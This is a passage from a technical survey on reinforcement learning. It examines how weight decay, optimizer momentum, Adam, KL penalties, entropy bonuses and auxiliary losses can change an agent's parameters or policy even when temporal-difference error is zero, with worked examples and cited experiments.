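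They tracked the rank over 200 million frames in four games, with three runs of each agent. It stayed high in Pong, where points are frequent, but declined in games with sparse rewards. It collapsed most severely in QR-DQN, a distributional agent. This fits the theory, because QR-DQN has many outputs for each action, and without reward all of them learn to predict zero. In one run on the version of Pong without negative rewards, the agent began to improve only after its features had recovered. A high rank seemed necessary for progress but did not guarantee it.

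Lyle and colleagues do not report that the TD error was exactly zero in these runs, and their theory does not require it. When γ is 0.99 and every estimate is too high by the same amount, the TD error is only 1% of the mistake, as in the earlier comparison of Bellman and value errors. Over millions of updates, even an error that small can shrink the features substantially. In the theoretical model, the features and the error approach zero together, and setting the error to exactly zero would stop the collapse. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that a small error means little change, but not against the global version of the freezing argument.

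### The InFeR regularizer

To prevent this collapse, Lyle and colleagues add an auxiliary loss called Initial Feature Regularization, or InFeR. They attach 10 extra linear heads to the features and record what these heads would have predicted at the start of training. The loss is

Σ [gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀)]²

where gᵢ is the output of the ith extra head on observation x, θ₀ is the initial set of parameters, and β is 100. The loss has a weight of 0.1.

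InFeR changes the network's parameters from the first update, even if every TD error is zero. Because β is 100, each head has to produce 100 times its initial output, so the loss starts with a large gradient. The large scale amplifies the initial features as well as preserving them.

Adding InFeR to Rainbow improved overall results across 57 Atari games. Most of the gain came from games in which Rainbow played far below human level, including Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, DoubleDQN normally never scored, but with InFeR it overtook ordinary Rainbow during the last 40 million frames, although it still explored only by making occasional random moves.

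InFeR slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids and James Bond. Lyle and colleagues suspected that it left the network too little freedom to fit new values. When they doubled the width of the last hidden layer, the disadvantage shrank, disappeared or reversed, depending on the game. To test whether InFeR's benefit came only from having random features available, they gave the value head the features of a separate, untrained network. This did not help, so the benefit must come from how InFeR changes the training of the earlier layers.

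These feature changes do not always alter the value estimates right away. If w has shrunk to zero, then w · u is zero for every auxiliary task, and V(s) stays at zero however the features change. The changes begin to affect the value estimates when the agent finds its first reward, because the features then determine which other states gain value along with the rewarded one.

### A frozen head on a changing encoder

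The experiment closest to the brightness example concerns a policy instead of a value estimate. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3, an agent that practices inside its own world model, on a series of small grid puzzles. After the agent learned one puzzle, Nijjer froze the actor's weights and continued training the world model on the next puzzle, without replaying the old one. The agent's score on the first puzzle fell from about 0.96 out of 1 to 0, 0 and 0.07 in three runs. The features the actor received had changed so much that its frozen weights no longer produced the right actions.

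When the agent did replay old puzzles, the features still drifted, but the parts of the network that continued to train mostly adapted. The critic's average estimate in states from old puzzles rose from 0.84 to 0.91, and the reward predictor remained accurate. However, the actor's performance collapsed on the hardest of four puzzles, even though it was still training.

The frozen-actor result shows how much damage a changing encoder can do to a fixed head, but it does not measure how far an auxiliary loss would move a value estimate when TD error is zero. Nijjer froze a policy head rather than a value head, switched the training data to a new puzzle, and did not select states by their TD error. The world model was also trained to predict the task reward.

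No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of an auxiliary loss on value estimates when TD error is zero. To test this directly, an experimenter could take a trained agent, select states where every sampled TD error is zero, and train on the auxiliary loss alone, without weight decay or momentum from earlier batches, while recording V(s). Running the test with the value head frozen would measure how far the auxiliary loss moves the estimates, and repeating it with the TD loss switched back on would measure how much of that movement the critic corrects.

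## Weight decay and optimizer momentum

The test just described leaves out weight decay and momentum because either can change the parameters of a network that has no error on any task. Weight decay can do this for as long as training continues, while momentum can do it until the effect of earlier errors fades.

### Decay in the loss and decay in the optimizer

A designer can shrink weights by adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. Its gradient is λθ, so a plain gradient step subtracts ηλθ. The designer can also leave the loss alone and have the optimizer multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. Under plain gradient descent these are the same thing. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they differ under Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of how large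 that parameter's gradients have been. Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the step in its usual modern form:

θ ← θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

Here m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The original paper multiplies the weights by 1 − λ instead of 1 − ηλ, so the same λ means much stronger decay there.)

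If nothing opposes AdamW's decay, a weight halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. For η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that is about 23,000 steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value in language-model training. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) describes AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates. The influence of each update fades exponentially, so if new updates stop, the network gradually loses everything it has learned.

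The predictions can shrink faster than the weights. In a network with three layers of weights, no biases, and ReLU units (which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise), halving every weight cuts the output to an eighth. The output therefore halves in a third of the time the weights take, or about every 7,700 steps.

Under Adam, an L2 penalty shrinks a weight by a fraction of about ηλ/√v̂ per step. As errors disappear, the gradients and √v̂ fall, so the weight shrinks faster. At √v̂ = 0.01, its half-life is about 230 steps instead of 23,000. An agent trained with Adam and an L2 penalty may therefore lose its weights fastest when its predictions have become accurate.

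The strength of AdamW's weight decay also depends on the learning rate, η. Reinforcement learning on language models often uses rates near one millionth. With λ = 0.1, the half-life of a weight is then about 7 million steps, and a run of 1,000 steps shrinks the weights by 0.01%. Decay makes premise 2 of the freezing argument false in such a run, but has little practical effect. Many designers also lower the learning rate to zero by the end of training, which *Straight to Zero* defends. Because AdamW multiplies its decay by η, the decay then stops too. Over 23,000 steps with λ = 0.1, lowering the rate linearly from 0.0003 to zero would leave a weight at 71% of its original size, compared with 50% at a constant rate.

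### A standing error in a one-state loop

Normally errors do oppose the decay. The simplest example is an agent with a single state, which receives a reward of 1 at every step and returns to where it was. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the state's only feature is 1, the value estimate is the weight itself, w, and

δ = 1 + 0.99w − w = 1 − 0.01w

Plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty changes w by η(1 − 0.01w − λw), which is zero when

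w = 1/(0.01 + λ)

With λ = 0.01, the weight settles at 50, half the true value. The TD error there is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and further training does not change it.

If the agent starts at exactly 100, where the TD error is zero, weight decay still lowers the estimate to 99.9 on the first step with η = 0.1. This creates a TD error of 0.001, which raises the estimate by only 0.0001 on the next step, while decay lowers it by another 0.1. The estimate covers half the distance to 50 in about 350 steps. The freezing argument is right that there is a point where this agent stops changing, but that point is 50, not 100 as the argument implies, because decay shrinks any nonzero weight even when the TD error is zero.

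Bootstrapping makes such a small penalty distort the estimate so much. If the agent were fitting a fixed target of 100, the same penalty would leave the estimate at 99. A bootstrapped target falls along with the estimate, so the TD error is again only 1% of the estimate's distance from the true value. The correction to the estimate is therefore 100 times weaker, while the penalty is as strong as before.

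| λ | Estimate with a fixed target of 100 | Estimate with TD learning | Standing TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.99 | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0.91 |

A target network does not prevent this. With the target network's estimate held at 100 and λ = 0.01, the learned estimate settles at 99.0. After the next refresh it settles at 98.0, and over many refreshes it falls to the same 50.

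AdamW usually leaves a much smaller standing error than plain gradient descent, because Adam scales up small gradients before weight decay is applied. A weight stays constant on average when its average gradient, divided by the gradient's typical size, equals λ times the weight. For a weight of 0.05 and λ = 0.1, that ratio is 0.5%, so a small but consistent error is enough to hold the weight in place. The table's figures, which are for plain gradient descent, would therefore badly overstate the effect in many modern agents.

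### Penalties and data from another policy

Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, study the same resting point for linear models with many features. In the present notation it is

w = (A + λI)⁻¹b

where b summarizes the rewards and A describes how the average TD update responds to each weight. In the one-state loop, A is 0.01 and b is 1. When the training data come from the policy the agent is evaluating, A behaves like a positive number. When they come from a different policy, A can have a negative eigenvalue, which means that in some direction TD updates push the weights away from the solution instead of toward it. A penalty of about the same size cancels that eigenvalue, and the formula then divides by nearly zero.

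The paper's main example has three states, with features that can represent the true values almost exactly. If 90% of the training samples come from the third state, the error becomes arbitrarily large as λ approaches 0.0634. The negative eigenvalue that causes this would also make step-by-step TD learning diverge without any penalty, so the penalty does not make a stable agent fail. But a designer who chose λ just above 0.0634 to stop the divergence would get an agent that converges to very inaccurate values.

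In another of their examples, no penalty strength does better than predicting zero everywhere. They also trained 100 tiny networks, with three hidden units each, on a nine-state problem. The penalty made the networks' results more alike but increased their error. For one distribution of training data, the error rose at a penalty of about 0.001 before falling again.

Much theoretical work relies on such penalties. *Regularized Q-learning* (2022) adds one so that Q-learning with a linear model converges, and *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) combines one with a target network. The second paper bounds the error in the learned values, but when Manek and Kolter applied the bound to their own example, the bound allowed an error about 2,000 times the size of the true values. In the second paper's experiments, the algorithms with a target network converged even without the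 penalty. Manek and Kolter still consider a penalty reasonable if designers test its strength over several orders of magnitude.

Pulling the weights toward their recent values avoids the lasting error that weight decay causes. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a linear model, using a target network is equivalent to ordinary TD learning plus a term proportional to the gap between the current weights and the older copy. With some data, this term pushes the weights away from the copy, which can destabilize learning. The paper proposes penalizing the difference between the current and older value estimates instead. Both terms become zero once the weights stop changing and the copy catches up, so neither changes which weights the network can settle at. In the one-state loop, for example, an estimate of 100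 would stay at 100.

### Layers followed by normalization

Weight decay can also change a network's weights without changing its outputs. Many networks use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. If decay shrinks every weight and bias in the layer by the same factor, the layer's raw outputs shrink by that factor too, and the division cancels the change.

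The decay changes how strongly the layer responds to the next error, because a smaller change is enough to turn the weight vector θ in a new direction when its norm ‖θ‖ is smaller. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this with an effective learning rate. For a learning rate η, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient steps and η/‖θ‖ when the optimizer first scales the gradient to a fixed length. Adam is closer to the second case. Each time the weights halve, the effective rate doubles under Adam and quadruples under plain gradient descent. After five half-lives without errors, or about 115,000 steps at the earlier settings, an Adam-trained layer would turn about 32 times as far in response to the same error.

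During ordinary training, gradient steps oppose the shrinkage caused by weight decay. The gradient of a normalized layer is at right angles to its weights, so each step slightly increases their norm. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) analyzes the balance between this growth and the decay. Under AdamW, the angle a layer turns per step does not depend on the size of its gradients, whereas under Adam with an L2 penalty it does, so some layers turn faster than others. If the temporal-difference errors disappear, the growth stops but weight decay continues to shrink the weights.

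Weight decay on the output layer changes the predictions, because no normalization follows that layer to cancel the change in scale. In the AdamW example, halving the output layer's weights would halve V(s), apart from any bias. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) likewise treats every linear layer except the output layer as normalized in its corrected decay. Normalization layers often have learned scales and offsets, and decay on those can also change the predictions.

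Lyle and colleagues use the effective learning rate to explain why weight decay often badly damages agents that learn Q-values. Without decay, the agent's weights grow during training, so its effective learning rate falls even if η is constant. To test whether this decline matters, they added normalization to Rainbow and repeatedly rescaled its weights to their original length. The rescaled agent often did worse than one whose weights could grow. When they also lowered η steadily from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, the rescaled agent beat the other versions they tried across 57 Atari games. They conclude that an agent can learn some parts of a value function only at a low effective rate. Weight decay would prevent this by keeping the weights short and the effective rate too high. The experiment fixed the length of the weights instead of applying decay, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

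### Decay in reinforcement learning agents

Controlled comparisons of decay in deep reinforcement learning are scarce. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Three of its four problems are image-recognition tasks, and the fourth is Slippery Ant, in which a simulated walking robot has to keep adapting as the friction of the ground changes. Networks without any regularizer gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks on all four problems. An L2 penalty, with or without layer normalization, prevented this in most cases, and the reported failures were all on image tasks. The most reliable method combined the L2 penalty with a reward for keeping the network's features varied, a reward that failed on all four problems without the penalty.

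This is good evidence that shrinking the weights can help an agent keep learning when its environment changes, which fits the idea that smaller weights respond more strongly to new errors. It doesn't show how far decay moves an accurate critic, because Slippery Ant creates new errors every time the friction changes, and Prakash and colleagues measured the robot's performance rather than its value estimates in situations it already predicted correctly.

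Some methods pull the weights toward their initial values instead of toward zero, but this still moves the fixed point. In the one-state loop with λ = 0.01, a weight that started at 20 would settle at 60, compared with 50 under decay toward zero, and still far below 100. Lyle and colleagues tested this method on supervised networks that had to memorize one set of random image labels after another. It was among the best methods in ordinary networks, but most of its advantage disappeared in networks with normalized layers and weights of fixed length. That result may not carry over to value learning, where bootstrapping weakens the force opposing the pull.

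Whether a critic's weights decay depends on its settings. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) lists Adam but no weight decay in its settings for Rainbow and the deep Q-network. Rojas and Lee's Breakout networks had no weight decay either, but one of verl's default set-ups includes it. A designer can also switch decay on by accident, because in PyTorch, a library for training networks, AdamW has a decay of 0.01 by default while Adam has none. The one-state loop is therefore possible for some agents but not for others.

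### Momentum after the errors stop

An optimizer with momentum moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

θ ← θ − ηm

where g is the current gradient and β is usually 0.9. If the gradients suddenly become zero, m shrinks by 10% per step, and the next steps are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on times the size of the last one. These add up to β/(1 − β) = 9, so the weight travels nine further steps' worth of its last velocity. About 90% of that movement happens within 22 steps.

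Suppose a cliffworld agent's estimate for the square next to the goal rises by 0.2 and reaches its target of exactly 50. The TD error is then zero, but momentum would carry the estimate to 51.8 if training never sampled that square again. If training keeps sampling the square, the next step raises the estimate to about 50.18, and the resulting error of −0.18 begins to push it back. Momentum spreads the effect of each TD error over later steps without adding to the total effect. Premise 2 is therefore false if it refers only to the current error, but roughly true if it refers to the errors over the last few dozen steps.

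TD learning complicates this because the old gradients may come from targets the agent no longer uses. Suppose the estimate for a square is 20 and its target is 35, so m builds up in the direction that raises the estimate. The agent then corrects its estimate for the next square, and the target falls to 20. The current error is zero, but m still moves the estimate toward 35. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2021), in *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning*, call such gradients doubly stale because both the network and its target have changed since the optimizer computed them.

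One study compared ordinary momentum with an ideal version that recomputes the recent gradients with the current parameters at every step. The ideal version is too slow for practical use, so the researchers also developed an approximate correction. In supervised learning, the correction made almost no difference. Both the ideal version and the correction reduced the error when a network learned the value of a fixed policy for Mountain Car, a small control problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. A simpler form of the correction also helped a larger network evaluate an expert's policy in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

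The improvement depended on interference. When each feature responded to only a small region of the problem, the targets hardly drifted and every version of momentum performed about the same. Widening the features so that they overlapped increased both the drift and the benefit of correcting for it. When the agents also had to improve their policies, the correction cut the drift by a factor of two to three but barely improved their scores, if at all. Stale momentum therefore measurably moves value estimates, but these experiments give little reason to think it greatly affects what an agent learns to do.

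### Small errors under Adam

Adam also keeps v̂, a running average of squared gradients, and divides each step by √v̂, so a steady gradient of 0.001 produces nearly the same step as a steady gradient of 1. Adam adds a constant, ε, to √v̂, which shrinks the step when gradients are small compared with ε. With the common value of 0.00000001, even a steady gradient of one millionth produces 99% of a full step. Asadi and colleagues' Rainbow agent used 0.00015, which reduces that step to less than 1% of a full step.

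When small gradients point in random directions, they largely cancel out in m̂, Adam's running average of gradients, but not in v̂, its running average of squared gradients. With Adam's usual settings, a typical step is then about 23% of the learning rate, whether the random errors are large or tiny. If nothing counteracts them, 10,000 such steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 would typically move a weight by about 0.03. Lyle and colleagues point to a benefit of Adam's gradient rescaling in normalized networks, where inactive units receive very small gradients and Adam can enlarge these enough to make the units active again.

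Adam's enlargement of small gradients matters for premise 1, because an agent's parameters may still change almost as fast when its errors are nearly zero as when they are large. The enlargement has no effect on a gradient of exactly zero. If every gradient becomes exactly zero, m̂ decays much faster than √v̂, so the parameters move about as far as they would with ordinary momentum and then stop.

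Adam's running averages also affect the size of updates when errors return. The contribution of past gradients to the average of squared gradients, v̂, takes about 2,300 steps to fall by 90%, compared with 22 steps for m̂. If errors have been zero for so long that both averages are near zero, and a series of equal gradients follows, the first step is about 3 times the learning rate. Within about 12 steps, the step size rises to more than 6 times the learning rate, because m̂ approaches the new gradient much faster than √v̂ approaches its magnitude.

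Each time an agent refreshes its target network, its temporal-difference errors change. Rainbow normally does this every 8,000 updates. In 12 Atari games, Asadi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Adam's average gradient and the current gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It averaged 0.389 just before a refresh and −0.002 just after. They therefore cleared both of Adam's running averages at each refresh, which also restarts the correction Adam applies early in training, when its averages are still too close to zero.

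These resets improved Rainbow on the 12 games at every refresh interval tested except a single update, which gave Adam no time to accumulate past gradients. With resets and a refresh every 1,000 updates, Rainbow also outperformed the standard agent across 55 games. Clearing v̂ alone was quite effective, while clearing m̂ alone did not help much. This fits the fact that an outdated scale in v̂ distorts the steps for thousands of the 8,000 updates, while outdated directions in m̂ fade within a few dozen. For SAC, which moves its target network a little after every update, occasional resets gave only a small benefit.

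Unlike momentum, weight decay needs no earlier errors and does not fade soon after the errors vanish. Suppose AdamW is training a weight of 0.05 with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, and the weight's last step before the errors vanished was a typical 23% of the learning rate. Momentum moves the weight about 0.0006 further and stops after a few dozen steps. Decay moves it only 0.0000015 per step at first, but matches that distance after about 400 steps and halves the weight after 23,000, unless new prediction errors oppose it. Decay does not shrink every prediction equally, so it can also change which action the agent prefers. Where several sets of weights predict equally well, decay keeps moving the network toward the set with the smallest weights.

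## KL penalties and entropy bonuses

KL penalties and entropy bonuses act on a network's policy, unlike weight decay, which acts on its parameters. As a separate loss, they can change the policy directly even when TD error is zero, but as part of the reward, they affect it only through that error.

### Divergence and entropy

In a single state, the KL divergence of the policy π from a reference policy π_ref is

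KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]

where the sum runs over the actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats. For a whole task, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) averages this quantity over the states the policy itself reaches.

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

If the reference policy gives each of n actions a probability of 1/n, the divergence is ln n − H(π), where H(π) is the policy's entropy. Since ln n is constant, an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty toward the uniform policy only by a constant, and the two have the same gradient. For example, a policy of (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325 and a divergence from uniform of 0.368, which add up to ln 2, or 0.693.

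### A separate loss at zero advantage

Suppose an agent can go left or right, receives a reward of 1 either way, and the episode ends. The critic predicts 1, so every TD error and every advantage is zero. The current policy is (0.9, 0.1), the reference is (0.2, 0.8), and the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15 nats

With two actions, a single logit z = ln[p/(1 − p)] describes the policy, where p is the chance of going left. Here z is 2.20, and the reference's logit is −1.39. The gradient of the divergence is

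dKL/dz = p(1 − p)(z − z_ref) = 0.09 × 3.58 ≈ 0.32

Training subtracts this gradient, so z falls. If the learning rate times β is 0.1, the first step lowers p from 0.9 to 0.897. After roughly 50 steps the agent goes left and right equally often, and its policy keeps shifting until it matches the reference. Both actions give the same reward, so the reward does not counteract the shift. Premise 2 of the freezing argument is therefore false for this agent.

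The critic, however, stays correct throughout, because any mixture of two actions that each give a reward of 1 has a value of 1. In larger problems too, if every possible action in every state has zero TD error, all policies have the same value, so no change of policy can make the critic wrong. The critic's error can become nonzero again only if the policy shifts toward actions that were missing from the recent data, or whose errors were zero only on average.

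Suppose going right gives a reward of 0 instead of 1, and the agent goes left 99% of the time. Ten visits in a row will all go left about 90% of the time. When they do, a critic that predicts 1 has no error on any of them, but the KL penalty still makes going right more likely. By the time the probability of going left has fallen to 0.9, the true value of the state is 0.9, and if the critic still predicts 1, one visit in ten produces an error of −1.

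Those errors now push the policy back toward going left. If the critic's estimate stays accurate as the policy changes, the reward's average pull on z is p(1 − p), and the penalty's average pull in the opposite direction is βp(1 − p)(z − z_ref). They balance when z − z_ref = 1/β. With β = 0.5, the agent then goes left 65% of the time and the state is worth 0.65, so the error is +0.35 after going left and −0.65 after going right. The penalty has turned a state with almost no sampled error into one with a large error on every visit, and it has lowered the correct value of any earlier state that leads there.

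### A penalty inside the reward

The designer can instead subtract the penalty from the reward, so that the agent receives r − β ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. The relevant error is then the regularized one:

δ_β = r − β ln[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + γV_β(s′) − V_β(s)

where V_β estimates the total discounted reward after penalties.

In the first example, both actions have a reward of 1 and β = 1. Under the policy (0.9, 0.1), the penalized reward is −0.50 for going left and 3.08 for going right, with an average of −0.15. A critic that predicts this average has errors of −0.36 and +3.23. These errors produce a policy gradient that averages 0.32 toward the reference, the same as before. But the penalty now acts through the error, so premise 2 still holds. Someone who compared the predictions only with the raw reward could find no error and still see the policy change.

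This movement stops at a policy we can calculate. In a one-step problem, the agent maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a){r(a) − β ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)]}

Define a candidate policy

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln Z + β ln[π\*(a)/π_ref(a)]. Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − βKL(π‖π\*)

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero at π = π\* and negative everywhere else, so π\* is optimal. Under π\*, the penalized reward of every action equals β ln Z. The table shows this for rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 0.5.

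| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Optimal probability | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Raw reward | 1 | 0 |
| Raw reward minus its average | +0.35 | −0.65 |
| Penalty | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| Penalized reward | 0.41 | 0.41 |

A critic that predicts 0.41 has zero regularized error after either action, so neither the critic nor the policy changes. The penalty is larger for the action with the higher raw reward, which makes the two actions equally good once it is subtracted. A critic that predicted raw reward would have an error on every visit, because the two rewards differ.

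Training with the separate loss settled at the same 65%, but in that case the reward and the penalty cancel only on average, so individual samples keep moving the parameters. When the penalty is part of the reward, the freezing argument holds at the optimum, provided that "reward" means the penalized reward. Turner and Einhorn's action-conditioned rule, which they proposed partly to reduce the need for a KL penalty, also ends at π\* in their bandit, with β = 1 and the starting policy as the reference.

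In longer tasks, adding a KL penalty to the reward can lead to a different policy than adding it as a separate loss. The separate loss penalizes divergence only in the state being updated. A penalty in the reward also lowers the value of states from which the agent would later have to depart from the reference policy, so the agent may avoid those states.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

A language model can't compute a sum over every possible answer, so designers use its sampled answers to estimate the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two common estimators. For each sample, K1 is the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref), and K3 is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

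Both estimators average to the true divergence, but their gradients may not average to its gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed and ignores how the parameters affect which samples are drawn. Applying the paper's formulas to the (0.9, 0.1) policy shows the size of this effect. A positive number means the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient on z | Result in language-model training |
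|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.32 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.70 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.38 | Collapse |

When K1 is in the loss, its gradient is 0.1 after the agent goes left and −0.9 after it goes right. These average to zero because left is nine times as likely, so at zero advantage every sample still moves the policy, but in no consistent direction. When K3 is in the loss, its gradient is on average that of the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref‖π), which is p − p_ref. Unlike the true gradient, it does not shrink toward zero as the policy approaches certainty.

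In this example, using K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The penalty is 4.92 for going right and 0.73 for going left, although the reference is more likely to go right. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and high variance caused the collapses they observed, and the example shows that the bias can be large enough to reverse the penalty's effect.

They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When training with K1 in the loss was stable, the results resembled those without any penalty, as expected from the zero average gradient. K1 in the reward gave the best models. With β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, by a relative margin of about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. *Reinforcement Learning* reports another recommendation, to use half the squared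 log-ratio, which would also give the correct 0.32 in the loss.

### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, has the entropy bonus inside the quantity its critic predicts. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, contrast this with earlier agents that used entropy only to regularize the policy update. SAC's critic trains Q(s,a) toward the target

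r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)]

where the agent samples a′ from its current policy. The weight α, called the temperature, sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. The actor then moves the policy in each state toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). This is the regularized optimum again, with a uniform reference, α in place of β and Q in place of r.

With Q-values of 1 and 0 and α = 0.5, the best policy is about (0.88, 0.12). At that policy, Q − α ln π is 1.06 for both actions. The target for the preceding step is therefore the same whichever action the agent samples, and a correct critic has no temporal-difference error if the environment is deterministic.

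The actor can keep changing when the critic is exact and TD error is zero, as in TD3. Suppose the Q-values are exact but the policy is still (0.5, 0.5). The actor's loss then moves the policy toward (0.88, 0.12). As the policy improves, the state's soft value, which includes the entropy bonus, rises from 0.85 to 1.06, so the critic's estimate for the preceding step becomes too low. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating full rounds of evaluation and improvement converges to the best policy when a table stores the values. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which uses networks and takes partial steps of each kind.

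Even the term "soft TD error" has more than one meaning. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, use the entropy of the whole policy instead of the sampled action's log-probability:

δ_α = r + αH(π(·|s)) + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the example, if the Q-values are immediate rewards, these errors are +0.12 and −0.88 at the optimum. They average to zero, but neither is zero. The policy stays unchanged because a separate entropy gradient balances them. Replacing αH with −α ln π(a|s) makes both errors zero. To judge whether a SAC agent has reached zero error, we need to know which formula was used to calculate the error.

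Some critic errors have no effect on SAC's policy. Kleuker and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the policy gradient unchanged. They also tested critics whose targets add up rewards and entropy bonuses over several steps. An earlier study had found that including the bonus from every step was destabilizing, and kept only the last bonus. But in about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks, the version with every bonus improved performance when it learned from stored experience, most clearly in continuous control.

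### Automatic temperature tuning

The best temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, and a poor choice can badly hurt performance. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore adjust α during training to keep the policy's entropy near a target, H_target. The loss for α is the average of −α[ln π(a|s) + H_target], whose gradient with respect to α is H(π) − H_target. Training lowers α when the policy's entropy is above the target and raises it when the entropy is below. This update contains neither reward nor TD error.

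Bista describes α as the multiplier in a constrained problem that requires entropy to be at least H_target. A common target is minus the number of action dimensions, or −1 per dimension. If an action component ranges from −1 to 1, a policy that spreads it evenly over an interval about 0.37 wide gives it an entropy of −1.

Changing α changes the correct soft values even if the environment stays the same. If the earlier agent with a single state, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99 has two identical actions, its best policy is (0.5, 0.5) at every temperature, with an entropy of 0.69. At α = 0.2, the entropy bonus adds 0.139 to each step's reward, so the soft value is 113.9. A critic that predicts this value has zero error, and the actor cannot improve its policy.

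If H_target is 0.5, the policy is more random than required, so α falls. Lowering α cannot make this policy less random, because the actions are identical, so α keeps falling toward zero. The soft value falls with it, reaching 106.9 at α = 0.1 and approaching 100 as α approaches zero. The critic's estimate has been too high since the first drop in α and has to keep decreasing, even though the reward and the policy never change. When actions differ in value, α can settle where the entropy meets its target, and the critic's errors can then disappear.

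The weight β on a KL penalty can also change during training. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, designers who train language models from human feedback often adjust β to keep the divergence near a target. Each adjustment changes π\*, so a policy that was optimal under the old weight has nonzero regularized errors under the new one.

### When every answer scores alike

Group-relative methods such as GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models to reason, have no critic and give every answer zero advantage when all the answers to a problem get the same score. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the GRPO loss then has zero gradient, so any remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if the loss includes one.

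A zero advantage here is only analogous to zero TD error, because it does not require accurate prediction. Eight wrong answers give the same zero advantages as eight right ones, even if a critic would have predicted success.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this case. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and selected 190 problems for which the answers were either all correct or all wrong. They trained the model on only those problems with GRPO. The advantages vanished, and the KL term dominated the updates. The researchers concluded that training on such problems mainly limits how far the policy departs from the reference and does little to improve the model's capabilities.

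This is good evidence that a KL term remains active when the reward signal disappears, but weaker evidence that the term changes a model much. Training of this kind usually starts from the reference model, where the gradient of the penalty is also zero, so something else has to move the policy before the penalty can pull it back. An occasional mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, could move it. Even 512 identical results are compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, at which nearly 5% of groups of eight answers would be mixed.

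*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) switched the terms of the loss on and off separately. The base model, which also had 1.5 billion parameters, solved 36.0% of 500 mathematics problems. With only weight decay and the KL penalty, its best score was 39.0%. With every term switched off, its best score was 39.8%, so the difference from 36.0% is probably noise from picking the best checkpoint. With only an entropy bonus, the score rose to 63.4% in 20 steps, although the model received no reward signal.

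The contrast arises because an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. The model starts at the reference policy, where the KL penalty has zero gradient, but far from the uniform policy, so the entropy bonus changes the parameters from the first step. The bonus had a weight of only 0.001, but if it is the only loss, Adam's rescaling largely cancels the effect of that weight.

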